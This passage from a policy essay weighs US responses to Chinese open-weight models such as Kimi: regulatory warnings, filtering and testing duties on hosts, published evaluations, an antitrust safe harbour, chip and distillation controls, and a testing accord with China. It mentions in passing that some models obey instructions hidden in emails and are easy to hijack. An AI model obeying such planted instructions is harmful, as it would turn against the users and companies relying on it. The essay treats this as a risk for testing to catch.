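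Instead of a ban, Amodei asked for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The first two would also protect Anthropic's lead over its Chinese rivals, so they serve the company's commercial interest as well as its stated safety concerns. Still, Anthropic has denied that it sought a ban, and none of its published proposals includes one.

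### Warnings meant to deter companies

A government can discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them. If officials hint at a ban, a company that spends weeks adapting its software to a model such as Kimi risks having to remove the model later. Its lawyers may advise against using the model even though it is legal.

Dean Ball, who had proposed the developer certification system described earlier and had since joined OpenAI, caused an argument about this in July 2026. Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) reports that he said the administration would eventually settle on creating regulatory risk around Chinese models as "their best strategy". Some readers took this prediction as advice. *Debate on Open-Weight Models*, from it-daily, treats it as a proposal and quotes Sacks's reply that "weaponizing regulatory uncertainty as a competitive tool should be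 completely unacceptable".

In a later post, Ball denied recommending such a policy and called it "ill-justified soft-law discouragement". The wording Axios reports is closer to a prediction than a recommendation, but Ball's employer would benefit from the policy, so "best strategy" was bound to sound like approval.

There is little sign that warnings have worked so far. Chinese models made most of their gains on OpenRouter after Lutnick warned against relying on foreign AI in 2025. Those gains might have been larger without the warning, and large companies with cautious lawyers may have heeded it even if developers who use OpenRouter did not. NPR's report that companies avoid publicising their use of Chinese models suggests that warnings may also make use harder to see.

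A warning about a specific flaw in a model is more useful than a vague threat. If a company learns that a certain model often obeys instructions hidden in emails, it can test for the problem, choose another model or limit what its agent may do. A general warning that Chinese models may become a legal risk contains no information about safety, and gives the company no more reason to avoid the least safe Chinese models than the safest ones.

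### Duties on hosts

Hosts are the largest gap in the American frontier laws that a legislature could easily fill. A law could require any host above a certain size to do the following:

1. Test each model in the form in which it sells it, since Lindy found that the same model behaved differently on different hosts.
2. Filter requests for help with the most serious crimes, such as making biological weapons.
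3. Close the accounts of customers who repeatedly make such requests.
4. Install corrected versions, and withdraw a model if a regulator finds it too dangerous.

This would apply to an American company selling access to Kimi whether or not Moonshot cooperated. But few have publicly backed the idea. Anthropic's three measures do not include it, and Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks AI, which all host open-weight models, signed the statement against premature restrictions. No law of this kind has yet tested the idea, but the earlier figures give some idea of the cost.

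Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* observes that competition among hosts pushes their prices towards the cost of computing. If computing makes up the whole price of $0.23 per million tokens, filters like Anthropic's newer ones, which add about 1 percent to computation, would raise the price by about a fifth of a cent. Filters like its first ones, which added 23.7 percent, would raise it to about $0.28. Either way, the hosted model would remain far cheaper than the average closed one.

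If the law covered only some hosts, customers might still leave for the others. Demirer and colleagues' price elasticity of just above 1 implies that covered hosts could lose about a fifth of their use with the expensive filters and about 1 percent with the cheaper ones. A legislature could limit this switching by covering every host with American customers, wherever its servers are.

Privacy is a harder problem. Some customers choose a host because it promises not to keep or read their prompts. If the law required hosts to monitor use, these customers could run the model themselves, and the internet scans of computers running Ollama suggest that many would do so carelessly. A filter that checks requests automatically and keeps no record of harmless ones would give them less reason to leave.

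The effect of host duties on harm would depend on where the harm occurs. In the earlier example, the alternative causes 30 units of harm per unit of use and the break-even share is 9 percent. Suppose 70 percent of the use that shifts goes to hosts, and a new duty halves the harm there.

| Harm before the duty | Average harm after it | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|
| 30 everywhere | 19.5 | 17% |
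| 15 on hosts, 65 elsewhere | 24.75 | 12% |

In the first row, nearly twice as large a share of users can leave before the frontier rule does more harm than good. The improvement is much smaller in the second row, where most of the harm comes from people who run the model privately. The second row is probably more realistic for deliberate crime, and the first for mistakes by ordinary companies' agents.

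### Testing with published results

Government testing has the widest support of these measures. Amodei wants it to be mandatory, OpenAI wants fast evaluations, and even the joint statement calls for "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation". Bessent said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, but Axios noted that the United States had no detailed safety standards for its own models.

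The disagreement is about what should happen when a model fails. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed letting the government block releases that fail independent tests, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue. Sacks preferred targeted safeguards. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) interprets his position as a response to Anthropic that America would be creating an approval process Beijing would never follow. In Massachusetts, Anthropic supported a bill requiring independent tests every six months with public reports, while OpenAI endorsed a version without that requirement.

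Sacks is right that an American regulator cannot stop Moonshot from publishing weights in China. But it could forbid American hosts to sell a model that failed testing, or require them to add stronger filters before they sell it. Combining testing with rules for hosts would therefore treat American and Chinese models more equally than a law that applies only to developers.

Publishing test results can also help even when no one has the power to block a model. A hospital can avoid a model that is easy to hijack, and defenders can learn which attacks anyone will soon be able to carry out. Criminals might also use the results to find the model with the weakest safeguards, though they can already find thousands of models with none.

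Official assessments of open-weight models are less useful when they come out after the weights. The assessment of Kimi K3 came out before its weights, but AISI's assessment of the more dangerous Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after that model's weights were released. The US government's voluntary review excludes open-weight models, so nothing ensures that the next assessment will come out before the weights do.

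It is also unclear whether publicity makes Chinese developers more careful. GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better than the DeepSeek models that CAISI had criticised nine months earlier, but a different company, Z.ai, built it and may have made the improvement for its own customers rather than in response to the criticism. Moonshot's decision to review its models after Mindgard reported a failure is more direct evidence that outside testing can prompt a response, although the review may not lead to safer models.

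### A safe harbour for American open weights

If people turn to Chinese open-weight models because they lack good American ones, a government could encourage more American releases. Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose a way to do this in an October 2026 paper for the Manhattan Institute. The leading developers want to cooperate against theft and distillation, but antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between competitors, makes this risky. Under their proposal, Congress would give the developers a safe harbour from antitrust liability. In return, companies that used it would have to release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once those models had passed an independent risk evaluation.

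Gupta and colleagues argue that American open releases are one-off events rather than part of a regular schedule, so developers cannot plan around them. A single release can also fall behind quickly. Kimi K2 Thinking had overtaken OpenAI's gpt-oss on most benchmarks within about three months.

The same fact makes the proposal harder to carry out. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so if an American company waited a year to release a model's weights, developers could already get a stronger model from China for free. To compete, the company would have to release weights within a few months, giving defenders less time to prepare for the model's abilities. Companies would also be giving away a product customers were still paying for, and they worry that rivals would use the weights for distillation. Protection from antitrust lawsuits may not be enough to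 persuade them.

With American weights, agencies and companies would no longer depend on a developer subject to Chinese law, and the political censorship would probably go away. Security teams would also benefit, because, as Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* notes, the safeguards on closed models can prevent people from finding and repairing flaws. But anyone could remove the safeguards from an American model as easily as from a Chinese one, and most uncensored models are already modified versions of Western models. The independent evaluation therefore matters more to safety than the developer's nationality.

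### Slowing the alternatives down

Controls on chips and distillation work by making Chinese models less capable, which would give users less reason to switch. In September 2026, American security agencies said that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from leading American models since late 2024. The Commerce Department introduced a rule late that year, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes it as part of a clampdown on methods that Chinese developers have long relied on.

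It is too early to know what effect the rule has had. Earlier chip controls did not prevent DeepSeek from building R1, and smugglers got around them. Fedasiuk expects action against distillation to slow Chinese progress but not stop it, because companies like DeepSeek and Moonshot also do serious research of their own. He would punish fraud such as the use of false accounts but leave distillation itself legal, since every AI company uses it and nobody could enforce a ban. Even a few months' delay would help defenders, and it would delay dangerous abilities as well as useful ones.

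### Agreement with China

Amodei acknowledges that mandatory testing would have to be global to be effective, "which means even the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] would need to be on board". He thinks limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible, because China has as much to fear from an epidemic as anyone else. On July 28, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a broader request for the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

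China's public position is somewhat encouraging. President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai in July that AI must remain under human control, and he welcomed a new 29-country World AI Cooperation Organization based in the city. But he also called open-source AI a "historic opportunity", so China is unlikely to accept rules that mainly restrict open weights. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) considers the new organisation a competitive move to counter American influence over global rules. It also advises Britain not to copy any tighter American limits on Chinese models, which suggests even close allies might not join a ban.

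A narrow agreement might cover only testing for biological and cyber risks before a developer publishes weights. Open-weight models would be unusually easy to check. Once Moonshot had published a model, American testers could run the same weights and verify the reported results without access to anything in China. China could not check a closed American model this way unless the company gave it access. Neither country could use this method on a model that the other had trained in secret for its armed forces, and Amodei regards such models as the greater danger.
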